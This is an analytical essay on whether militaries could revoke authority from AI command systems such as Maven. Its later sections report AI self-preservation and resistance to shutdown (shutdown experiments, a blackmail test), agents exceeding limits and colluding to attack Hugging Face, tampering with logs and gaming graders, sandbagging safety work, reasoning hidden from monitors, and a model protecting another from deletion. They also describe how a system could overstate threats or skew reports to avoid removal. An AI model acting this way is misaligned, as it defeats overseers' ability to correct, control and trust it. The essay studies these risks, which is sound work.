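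Voters would hardly notice Maven's cost. Its $1.5 billion budget is less than five dollars a year for each American, and nobody has to queue for anything because of it. The people most harmed by its mistakes live near its users' targets and do not vote in American elections. ARI reports that targeting errors occurred in the war with Iran and that it is unclear whether analysts could really assess the software's recommendations. Senators wrote to Hegseth in March to ask about civilian casualties. They can learn that a strike went wrong much more easily than whether a proposal from the software led to it.

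Maven is far less secret than the cable interception that lasted until 1975. Newspapers report on it, and Palantir publishes demonstrations. But *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who directed the program when Vincent asked in November, and that the office in charge had removed most of its officials from its website. Voters can know that the system exists without knowing which decisions it affects.

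The low cost of AI command systems also weakens the budget pressure that shrank the Army after the public stopped writing letters. A president who had to find savings under Truman's remainder method would save more by dismissing analysts and keeping the software than by dropping the software and keeping them.

Switching off a program brings no soldiers home, so families would not write to Congress to demand it. Without Maven, the Army would have to grow or work more slowly. To keep the same pace by the old methods, a corps would need something like 2,000 people where it now uses 20, and it would have to recruit them or take them from other duties. Soldiers' families would then have a reason to want the software kept.

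Those who gain from keeping it are easier to identify. They include Palantir, the officers responsible for the program and the many users who, in Mazol's account, want access as soon as they see what Maven can do. More generally, ARI says that programs gain constituencies during procurement and that units then come to depend on the programs.

Some people do want limits, including arms control groups and employees of AI companies. In 2018 Google employees protested against the company's part in Project Maven, and Google withdrew. Palantir took over the work soon afterwards, and the project grew.

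### Could staffs go back to the old way?

The older way of planning strikes still exists, and many of the officers who used it before Maven are still serving, just as the purchasing managers of 1945 had bought copper on the open market before the war. The old method, which Stanley described as people "literally moving detections left and right" between eight or nine systems, was slow but worked.

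The Army is now building Maven into the education of its staff officers. *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training* (U.S. Army) describes a week of instruction for trainers in February 2026 and plans for a standard eight-hour course for operators. Someone who joins a headquarters next year may never learn to do the job without Maven. The older systems it replaced will need money and technicians to stay usable, and few commanders will want to pay for them as well as Maven.

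Suppose, for illustration, that a fifth of the people who know how to work without the software leave or lose the skill each year. After four years, about as long as the United States fought in the Second World War, 41 percent would remain, and after ten years 11 percent would. The length of a war may therefore matter more than how much authority the software held. Regular exercises without the software would slow the decline, and a legal requirement for manual control would achieve little without such exercises.

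Apart from the problem of skill, the older method suited an army with fewer cameras. In 2022 an executive at the satellite company Maxar told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to look through a single day of the company's images. A headquarters without AI would leave most of its images unseen. Stanley says "the way we've always done it is the most risky course of action". His job is to promote the system, but a commander who went back to the old method would still have to answer that objection.

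### A rival that cannot be seen to disarm

The Soviet Union sent most of its soldiers home after 1945, although American leaders doubted it at the time. Inspectors can check military reductions by counting divisions and tanks. A promise to remove AI from military headquarters would be harder to check, because a government could keep a copy on a server, where satellites could not detect it, and reinstall it in an afternoon.

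Rivals may also find it hard to stop automating at the same point. In *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (Center for a New American Security, 2026), Paul Scharre describes how one side's drone swarms would move too fast for people to follow, so the other side would automate its response. He expects people to supervise less of what AI does as they hand it more tasks. On this account, a commander who put people back in charge would be slower than an opponent who had not. Scharre does not think losing control is inevitable, and he wants the Pentagon to adopt AI faster while keeping it under human control. He also believes that bureaucracy, slow purchasing and military culture hold back adoption much more than ethical concerns do.

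The speed of software could also make withdrawal less frightening. An army needs many months to rebuild a disbanded division. If it could switch an AI system back on within hours, it would lose little by going without one in peacetime. But a system that staffs keep updated and ready for the next emergency resembles the 36 emergency laws that Truman left in place in 1947 while telling agencies to stop using them.

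### The case for easy withdrawal

Someone who expects withdrawal to be easy could accept all of this and still argue that it doesn't apply to AI command systems. The conditions of 1945 mattered because demobilization was an enormous job, which needed ships, clerks and the cooperation of millions of people. The Pentagon could stop using Maven without having to bring anyone home or provide jobs and pensions. It would only have to close some accounts and cut the system off from its networks, which an order could do in a day.

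The supplier also could not easily withhold the army's information. The Marine Corps describes Maven as a government-owned, contractor-operated platform whose data belongs to the Defense Department. Stanley has said more generally that he is willing to license software instead of owning it. Licensing might weaken the Pentagon's position in future, but a customer can also let a license lapse.

Staffs may be more adaptable than people worried about lost skills assume. Army War College (2026) describes how I Corps, a large Army headquarters, adopted Maven in six weeks. A headquarters that can change how it works that quickly may also be able to change back, at least while its officers remember the old way.

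Officials also disagree about how deeply AI has entered the military. A former official told Vincent that it was "interwoven" throughout the networks, especially in Maven. But another official, interviewed in September, warned her against overselling it, saying that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with a commercial model. The complaint was about the Pentagon's general office tools, which had fewer features than commercial products, so we can infer little about Maven from it. It does suggest that much of the department could still manage without AI.

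Congress can also control a system directly by refusing to pay for it. To do so, it does not need to understand how the system works or win the kind of cooperation that price control needed from ranchers and shoppers. The Pentagon cannot lawfully spend money that Congress has forbidden it to spend. This power is less useful during a war, when few members want to vote against equipment that troops are using, but the argument from 1945 is about what happens afterwards.

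The best evidence that this authority could be withdrawn easily comes from the Patriot, a U.S. Army air defense system that can shoot down aircraft and missiles with little human action. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado and killed its crew of two. The operator had less than ten seconds to decide whether to fire. In response, the Army ordered crews to keep their launchers on standby, so that nobody could fire without first taking a deliberate step.

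Less than two weeks later a Patriot shot down an American Navy fighter and killed its pilot. According to ARI, which draws on a 2017 study by the engineering psychologist John Hawley, the officer directing the batteries had ordered the launchers from standby to ready as a precaution. He either did not know or did not remember that the system would then fire by itself. The military then in effect took the Patriot offline for the rest of the invasion, according to CNAS.

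Commanders withdrew authority from an automated weapon in the middle of a war, without a law, an election or a public campaign. They no longer trusted the weapon, so they did not need an expiry date on its authority. This is a counterexample to the claim that armies cannot give up automation once they have it.

The circumstances made it easier to take the Patriot out of service, though. The victims were on the commanders' own side, so nobody could overlook the mistake. Iraq's air force was not flying, so the invasion lost little protection against aircraft. The war of movement ended within weeks, and the Patriot later returned to service. If Iraqi bombers had been attacking every night, the commanders might have kept the Patriot running and accepted the risk.

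The standby order was an attempt to take back part of the authority, and it failed because the person with formal control misunderstood what his order would do. Turning the whole system off worked. An army that tried to keep Maven as an "adviser" while returning the decisions to people would be attempting something closer to the standby order, with software whose behavior is much harder to predict than that of the Patriot, which followed fixed rules.

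A Patriot battery is also one weapon among many, and the rest of the army can carry on when it goes offline. Maven supplies the map that other units work from. Switching it off would be inconvenient on a quiet day, but during a battle it could leave a headquarters without a common picture of its own forces.

### How the Pentagon removed Claude

In 2026 the Pentagon did remove an important piece of AI from Maven during a war: Claude, a language model made by the American company Anthropic. Claude had been the first leading commercial model on the military's classified networks, after Anthropic and Palantir announced a partnership in November 2024. A language model lets analysts question Maven in ordinary English. CSIS describes other apparent uses, such as finding patterns in thousands of detections and suggesting courses of action. One anonymous official estimated that such models made targeting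 five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from the software that recognizes objects in images.

The dispute began when the Pentagon and Anthropic renegotiated a contract from July 2025. Anthropic's terms barred using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon wanted to remove those limits and allow any lawful use, and Anthropic refused.

On 27 February 2026 President Donald Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, PBS News' *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* (2026) reports. He allowed six months for the change. Soon after the Pentagon's deadline passed, Hegseth labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk and barred military contractors from doing business with it, according to WBHM's *President Trump bans Anthropic from use in government systems*.

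Within days American forces were using Claude, through Maven, in the war with Iran. In mid-March Stanley said that it would take more than a month just to begin moving away from the Anthropic products in use there, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, explained that the department had relied on a single supplier. He could not immediately switch to another company's model because connecting one to a classified network takes a lot of work.

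The six months ended on 27 August, the same day that Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, struck down the measures against Anthropic. According to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), she said the Pentagon could decide that Anthropic's restrictions made Claude unsuitable and stop using it, but could not punish the company for refusing its terms. The government had also acted under a second law, which a different court was considering, and *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (Federal Times, 2026) reports that an appeals court upheld the blacklisting on 25 September. The lawsuits concerned how far the government could go against a supplier, not whether it could stop using a product.

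On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90 percent of the department's work had moved off Anthropic, and that everything in Maven had moved "months ago". He expected to finish by the end of the month, about seven months after Trump's order (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

If "months ago" meant at least two months, Maven changed models within about four and a half months of Trump's order. Michael was responsible for a project that was already past the president's deadline, so he had some reason to emphasize its progress. Even by his account, removing one component took months, although the president had ordered it, the Pentagon wanted it and other companies were eager to supply a replacement.

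### Changing the model and returning the role

The removal is good evidence for part of the argument from 1945. Civilian leaders ordered the military to remove an AI model in the middle of a war, and the military did so even though the model was helping to choose targets. The company that built the model could not prevent its removal. If a particular model turned out to be misaligned, replacing it with a different one might be exactly what a government needed to do, provided the model did not work against its own removal.

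But no decision went back to a person as a result. OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok took over work that Claude had been doing, and Michael said Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT better and found Grok much faster. The staff did not have to show that they could plan without a language model. The software that finds targets in images, the ranking of weapons and the shared map stayed in place. Similarly, the War Production Board's remaining orders had stayed in force after the board was abolished.

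The Pentagon dropped Claude because it wanted models that it could use more freely, and the supplier would not remove its limits on autonomous weapons and surveillance. The episode therefore does not prove that the military can give up AI, since it might not act as firmly when the aim is to use less.

Michael concluded that the department should never again depend on one model. That is sensible, and it should make each model quicker to replace. But a headquarters will then no longer have to manage without AI, even briefly, when one supplier's product fails or the supplier refuses to continue, so there will be fewer occasions to find out whether people can still do the work themselves. Testing this would require switching off every model in one headquarters for several weeks, not just Claude, and counting how many targets the staff could still find, check and reject on their own.

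## What if the system itself works against its removal?

Most soldiers in 1945 wanted to go home, and the officials who wanted to keep price control argued for it in public and lost. Nobody had to wonder whether the Office of Price Administration (OPA) was falsifying the price index to stay open. With a misaligned AI command system, a government would have to wonder whether the system was falsifying information to stay in use, because the system would supply much of the information used to decide whether it was still needed.

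Revocation, in the full sense of people making the decisions again, takes four steps:

1. The people in charge want to take the authority back.
2. They can see what the system is doing with it.
3. The system stops when they tell it to.
4. Something else can do the work.

| Step | What met it after 1945 | Where it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Wanting | Soldiers' families, shoppers, most agency heads | Income tax, which Congress preferred to keep |
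| Seeing | Agencies published their orders, and people felt them every day | Secret reading of cables, which Congress did not discover for decades |
| Stopping | Officials treated expired laws as binding | The same cable program, which outlived the legal power behind it |
| Replacing | Prewar markets, firms and offices still existed | The atomic program, which had no predecessor |

American officials hardly had to think about stopping, since even the OPA obeyed the expiry date on its price law.

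### How one weak step lowers the whole

If a government has a 90 percent chance of completing each step after completing the earlier ones, its chance of completing all four is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66 percent. The table shows variations on this case. All the figures are invented.

| Case | Wanting | Seeing | Stopping | Replacing | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every step strong | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 66% |
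| System usually ignores the order | 90% | 90% | 30% | 90% | 22% |
| Every step somewhat weaker | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 24% |
| Few people want to revoke | 10% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 7% |

A system that cut the chance of success at every step by 20 percentage points would do nearly as much damage as one that ignored most orders to stop, and nobody could point to a single act of disobedience. If the system ignores most orders to stop, doubling the chance that it stops doubles the overall chance of removing it, while perfecting one of the strong steps raises that chance only from 22 to 24 percent.

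A government can try more than once. If each yearly attempt had an independent 22 percent chance of success, it would have a 71 percent chance of succeeding within five years. But the attempts would not be independent, since whatever blocked the first would probably still block the next. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), from the AI safety group Apollo Research, separates "bounded" loss of control, which is very costly but possible to contain, from "strict" loss of control, which is permanent. A failure to withdraw authority is permanent only if it rules out later attempts, for example because nobody is left who can do the work by hand.

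### Why a system might resist

Philosophers disagree about how many AI systems would have any reason to resist removal. The usual argument for expecting resistance is that staying switched on helps with almost any goal. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) examines Elliott Thornley's formal version of this argument.

In a hypothetical case, an agent gives a score of 100 to staying on and 20 to being switched off. If it leaves the off switch alone, there is a 50% chance that somebody will press it, so the agent's expected score is 60. If it interferes with the switch, that chance falls to 10% and its expected score rises to 92. Thornley proves that, under six assumptions, such an agent will reliably interfere.

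One of these assumptions is that the agent cares only about results, not about interference itself. If interfering counted as a loss of 40, the agent's expected score for interfering would be 52, and it would leave the switch alone. Thorstad also points out that an agent may have many goals, including respect for what people want, and that some may conflict with staying on. He is right that no one can predict from the general argument how a particular system will behave.

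He adds that the technical remedies researchers have proposed carry a heavy "safety tax", meaning they make the system worse at its job. An army that is losing a war would be reluctant to use them.

### Resistance without refusal

A misaligned system could make people less willing to revoke its authority by overstating the remaining threat. Suppose that after an armistice, sensors along the line pick up 200 ambiguous movements a week, of which careful analysts would call 10 violations. If the system labels 30 of them as violations, violations appear three times as common. Each extra label is a plausible reading of a blurred image, so the officer who checks it finds no obvious mistake. In 1945 Douglas MacArthur publicly undercut the Army's estimates of how many troops the occupation needed. A headquarters that gets all its information from one system would have nobody able to challenge the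 system's estimates in this way.

The system could also shape the reports on its own performance. Suppose that of 100 strikes, 80 clearly hit the right target, 8 clearly did not, and 12 are uncertain. A report that leaves out the uncertain cases gives a success rate of 91 percent. One that counts them as failures gives 80 percent, and neither figure is false. Officials choose flattering measures too, but an auditor can usually find a colleague who remembers how they chose them. There might be no such witness to the system's choice.

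The system could also make itself hard to replace, by organizing data so that only it can use them well or by doing poor work when asked to help build a successor. There is some evidence that a current model can underperform selectively. According to SnipVote's *GPT-6 Astra sabotages AI safety efforts* (2026), an AI-written digest of an OpenAI report, GPT-6 Astra completed 40 percent fewer tasks when researchers framed them as safety research than when they framed them as work on AI capabilities. The monitors that read its written reasoning did not flag the difference. An army could be fooled in the same way if it judged a possible replacement by the existing system's reports on the project.

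A system could work against its removal without valuing its own survival. A targeting model that seeks its reviewers' approval can get it only while it has reviewers, and exaggerating a threat brings it more of them.

### Experiments on shutdown

The fullest study of whether models let people switch them off is by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, and Thorstad reviews it in detail. They gave 13 leading models a list of math problems. Partway through, they warned each model that asking for the next problem would run a script to switch it off. They counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted 88 to 95 percent of the time.

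When the researchers told the models to allow the shutdown, resistance fell to 2 percent for o3 and to zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67 percent of the time when told to accept shutdown even if that interrupted its task. Its resistance fell to 2 percent only when the researchers told it that shutdown took priority over any other instruction.

Researchers at Google DeepMind then reran the experiment with three models and told them exactly how to comply. Resistance disappeared, even when the researchers told the models that the shutdown was meant to wipe them and install a more capable system. A drive to survive does not easily explain this result. It seems more likely that the models were trying to finish the task and had received conflicting instructions.

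Thorstad gives further reasons not to read too much into the study. It covered one task, in which nobody could be harmed, and most of the trouble came from one of the 13 models. His case is strong against treating the experiment as proof that future systems will try to preserve themselves, but it offers an army less reassurance, because misunderstood instructions also made the Patriot battery fire on an American aircraft in 2003.

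In a better-known experiment, Claude 4 was given fictional emails from which it could infer that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor canceled the shutdown.

### The OpenAI incident of July 2026

In July 2026 a large number of AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own, acted together in ways nobody had asked for. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of them on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, and had meant to keep them isolated from one another. The main outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its investigators worked on OpenAI's premises for six days.

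Roughly 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Many of them had been trying to complete tasks that were impossible because of an oversight in the test. They were looking for a general way to get a passing score, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

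The agents divided up the work, and some risked failing their own task to run experiments whose results would help the others. Their written reasoning shows that they recognized the attack was outside their assignment. More than 90 percent of the 533 agents already active on the shared message board quickly joined in. At least one refused because it judged the activity malicious.

METR's investigation is most relevant to whether people can see what a system is doing. It found that at least 20 percent of the agents it studied showed a clear interest in altering the records of their own actions, and about 7 percent did so on a small scale. In the cases METR saw, the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, not people, but people were relying on the same records.

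The investigators also had some 1,300 extremely long transcripts, far too much to read themselves, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. One of these agents described a plainly deceptive act without making clear that it was deceptive. The main model they used had played a small part in the incident. Commenters on LessWrong, a forum where the *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* also appeared, said this method would be unacceptable if the models really were conspiring.

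They also complained that OpenAI limited the inquiry to seven questions and mostly to one week, and that it could redact the report. METR acknowledges these limits and says no redaction affected its conclusions, except where noted. The investigators could not run the main model involved, because OpenAI had by then deactivated it, encrypted it and barred its own researchers from using it.

OpenAI did stop the model, but not quickly. According to the company, agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May, and they continued to compromise OpenAI's infrastructure after the attack on Hugging Face ended on 13 July.

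### Google's tests of Gemini

The most reassuring recent result comes from Google. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) report that Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests built to tempt it to do so, though in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading.

*Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* describes two ways Google looks for sabotage. One uses simulated workplaces, and the other plants opportunities for sabotage in realistic settings based on the company's own research code. Earlier Gemini models did slightly worse than later ones. *Gram* (2026) tested them in 17 simulated scenarios that rewarded sabotage, and they misbehaved in about 2 to 3 percent of runs. Many of these cases were due to what *Gram* calls overeagerness, in which the model pursued its goal or played its role too hard. Two percent of the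 340 targets a day that American forces struck in Iran would be about seven, but ordinary work should produce a much lower rate, since it does not usually reward sabotage.

An overeager AI system can look disobedient. IT之家's *谷歌Gemini 4 Argon安全测试失控* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a test in which about 40 Gemini 4 Argon agents, told never to give up on an impossible task, carried on after researchers blocked their access.

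Google also published a warning about monitoring. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes Google's account of a small training run, separate from any released model, in which a penalty for cheating was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Words associated with cheating became 61 percent less common in that reasoning, but signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26 percent. The share of cases in which the model cheated without mentioning it rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent during the run.

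If the cheating grew by 26 percent, for every 100 cases at the start, 11 of them silent, there would have been 126 at the end, 46 of them silent. The monitors would have seen the number of cases fall from 89 to 80, an apparent improvement. Dragan and Popa give this as an example of why Google does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning. An army could easily make the same mistake by rejecting every proposal in which the software reported uncertainty.

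### Are these worries realistic?

Many of the experiments are contrived. In one, evidence of a supervisor's affair turns up in the same inbox as the shutdown notice, and a model trained on a great deal of fiction may just be continuing the story. The OpenAI incident answers part of this objection, because nobody staged it and the victim was a real company. Still, the test was unusual, since perhaps a third of its target programs were impossible to break into in the required way. Commanders also set impossible tasks, and an order to find every mobile missile launcher in a region before dawn may well be one.

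The strongest objection is that most of today's command software is too narrow to scheme. The part of Maven that draws a yellow box around a vehicle, for example, has no long-term aims. The objection is right about most of the software in use in 2026, but it gets weaker as the Pentagon connects general language models from the same companies and model families as those in the shutdown experiments. A narrow tool with no aims can also overstate a threat if its training rewarded it for finding things, and this would have the same effect on a government's wish to revoke the system's authority as deliberate exaggeration.

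Competition between suppliers makes replacement easier. The Pentagon could take Claude out of Maven because other companies wanted the work. Rival models might also check one another's threat estimates, which would help people see what each was doing. But models do not always act as rivals. LLMBase's *Google Gemini AI Model Self-Preservation Research Shows Deception to Protect Other Models* (2026) summarizes an experiment in which researchers at two University of California campuses asked Gemini 3 to clear storage space on a computer. This required deleting a smaller AI model, and Gemini refused. The agents in the OpenAI incident came from several models, all made by the same company, so agents from different suppliers might have cooperated less.

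Finally, people control the power supply. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* summarizes METR's assessment of agents inside Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. The assessment found that agents could plausibly start small unauthorized deployments of themselves, but could not make them robust against people actively trying to shut them down. Cutting the power is probably enough, in peacetime, to stop a system that runs in a few known data centers.

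It does not help with the other steps. Officers will not cut the power if they believe the enemy is about to attack, and the system may be their main source for that belief. The assessment also left out indirect ways of undermining human control, such as overstated threats and flattering reports.

### When nobody wants to revoke

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control even if no AI system works against its removal. In this account, governments and economies serve human interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but mostly because they depend on human labor. If AI does that work better and more cheaply, the dependence ends and people lose much of their influence. Officials who resist handing work to AI lose out to those who do not. People also stop learning skills they expect machines to take over, which makes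 the next handover easier.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that a government cannot mistreat its soldiers too badly, because they might overthrow it or stand aside while others do, and that individual soldiers can refuse orders. The researchers expect automation to weaken both checks. They also expect countries that rely on people for defense to fall behind those that do not.

The demobilization of 1945 depended on human labor. The soldiers who marched in Manila alarmed the War Department because the Army was made up of people like them, and even the clerks who processed discharges were waiting for their own. A headquarters that ran on software would have fewer people who could put pressure on it by protesting or leaving.

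In the table of invented probabilities, this is the case in which few people want to revoke the system's authority. If the chance that they want to is 10 percent, the overall chance of revocation is 7 percent. Making the system perfectly transparent, obedient and easy to replace would raise that only to 10 percent. Kulveit and colleagues make the same point more generally when they write that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions is not sufficient. They add that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

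A government that keeps a system it could still remove, as Congress kept the Joint Chiefs, has not lost control. The harder cases are those in which officials say they could go back whenever they liked but never check. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder form of disempowerment in which politicians still formally make the decisions but ask AI for advice on what to decide and even on what the law is. These politicians might sincerely not want to revoke anything, partly because of the advice they get from the software.

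Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this kind of scenario includes only feedback that makes matters worse and depicts a society sliding toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology opening a door and people deciding whether to go through it. Jedlička expects conflict over AI, perhaps severe, and thinks the mere expectation of very powerful AI could set it off before the technology arrives.

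The soldiers' protests and the meat shortage of 1946 support Jedlička's argument to some extent, because each soon forced a change of policy. But in both cases people were reacting to something that hurt them directly, and the government needed their cooperation. He may well be right about AI in offices, schools and courts, where millions of people would feel the change. His argument is weakest for armies, because the soldiers best placed to object to a command system would be relying on it to keep them alive.
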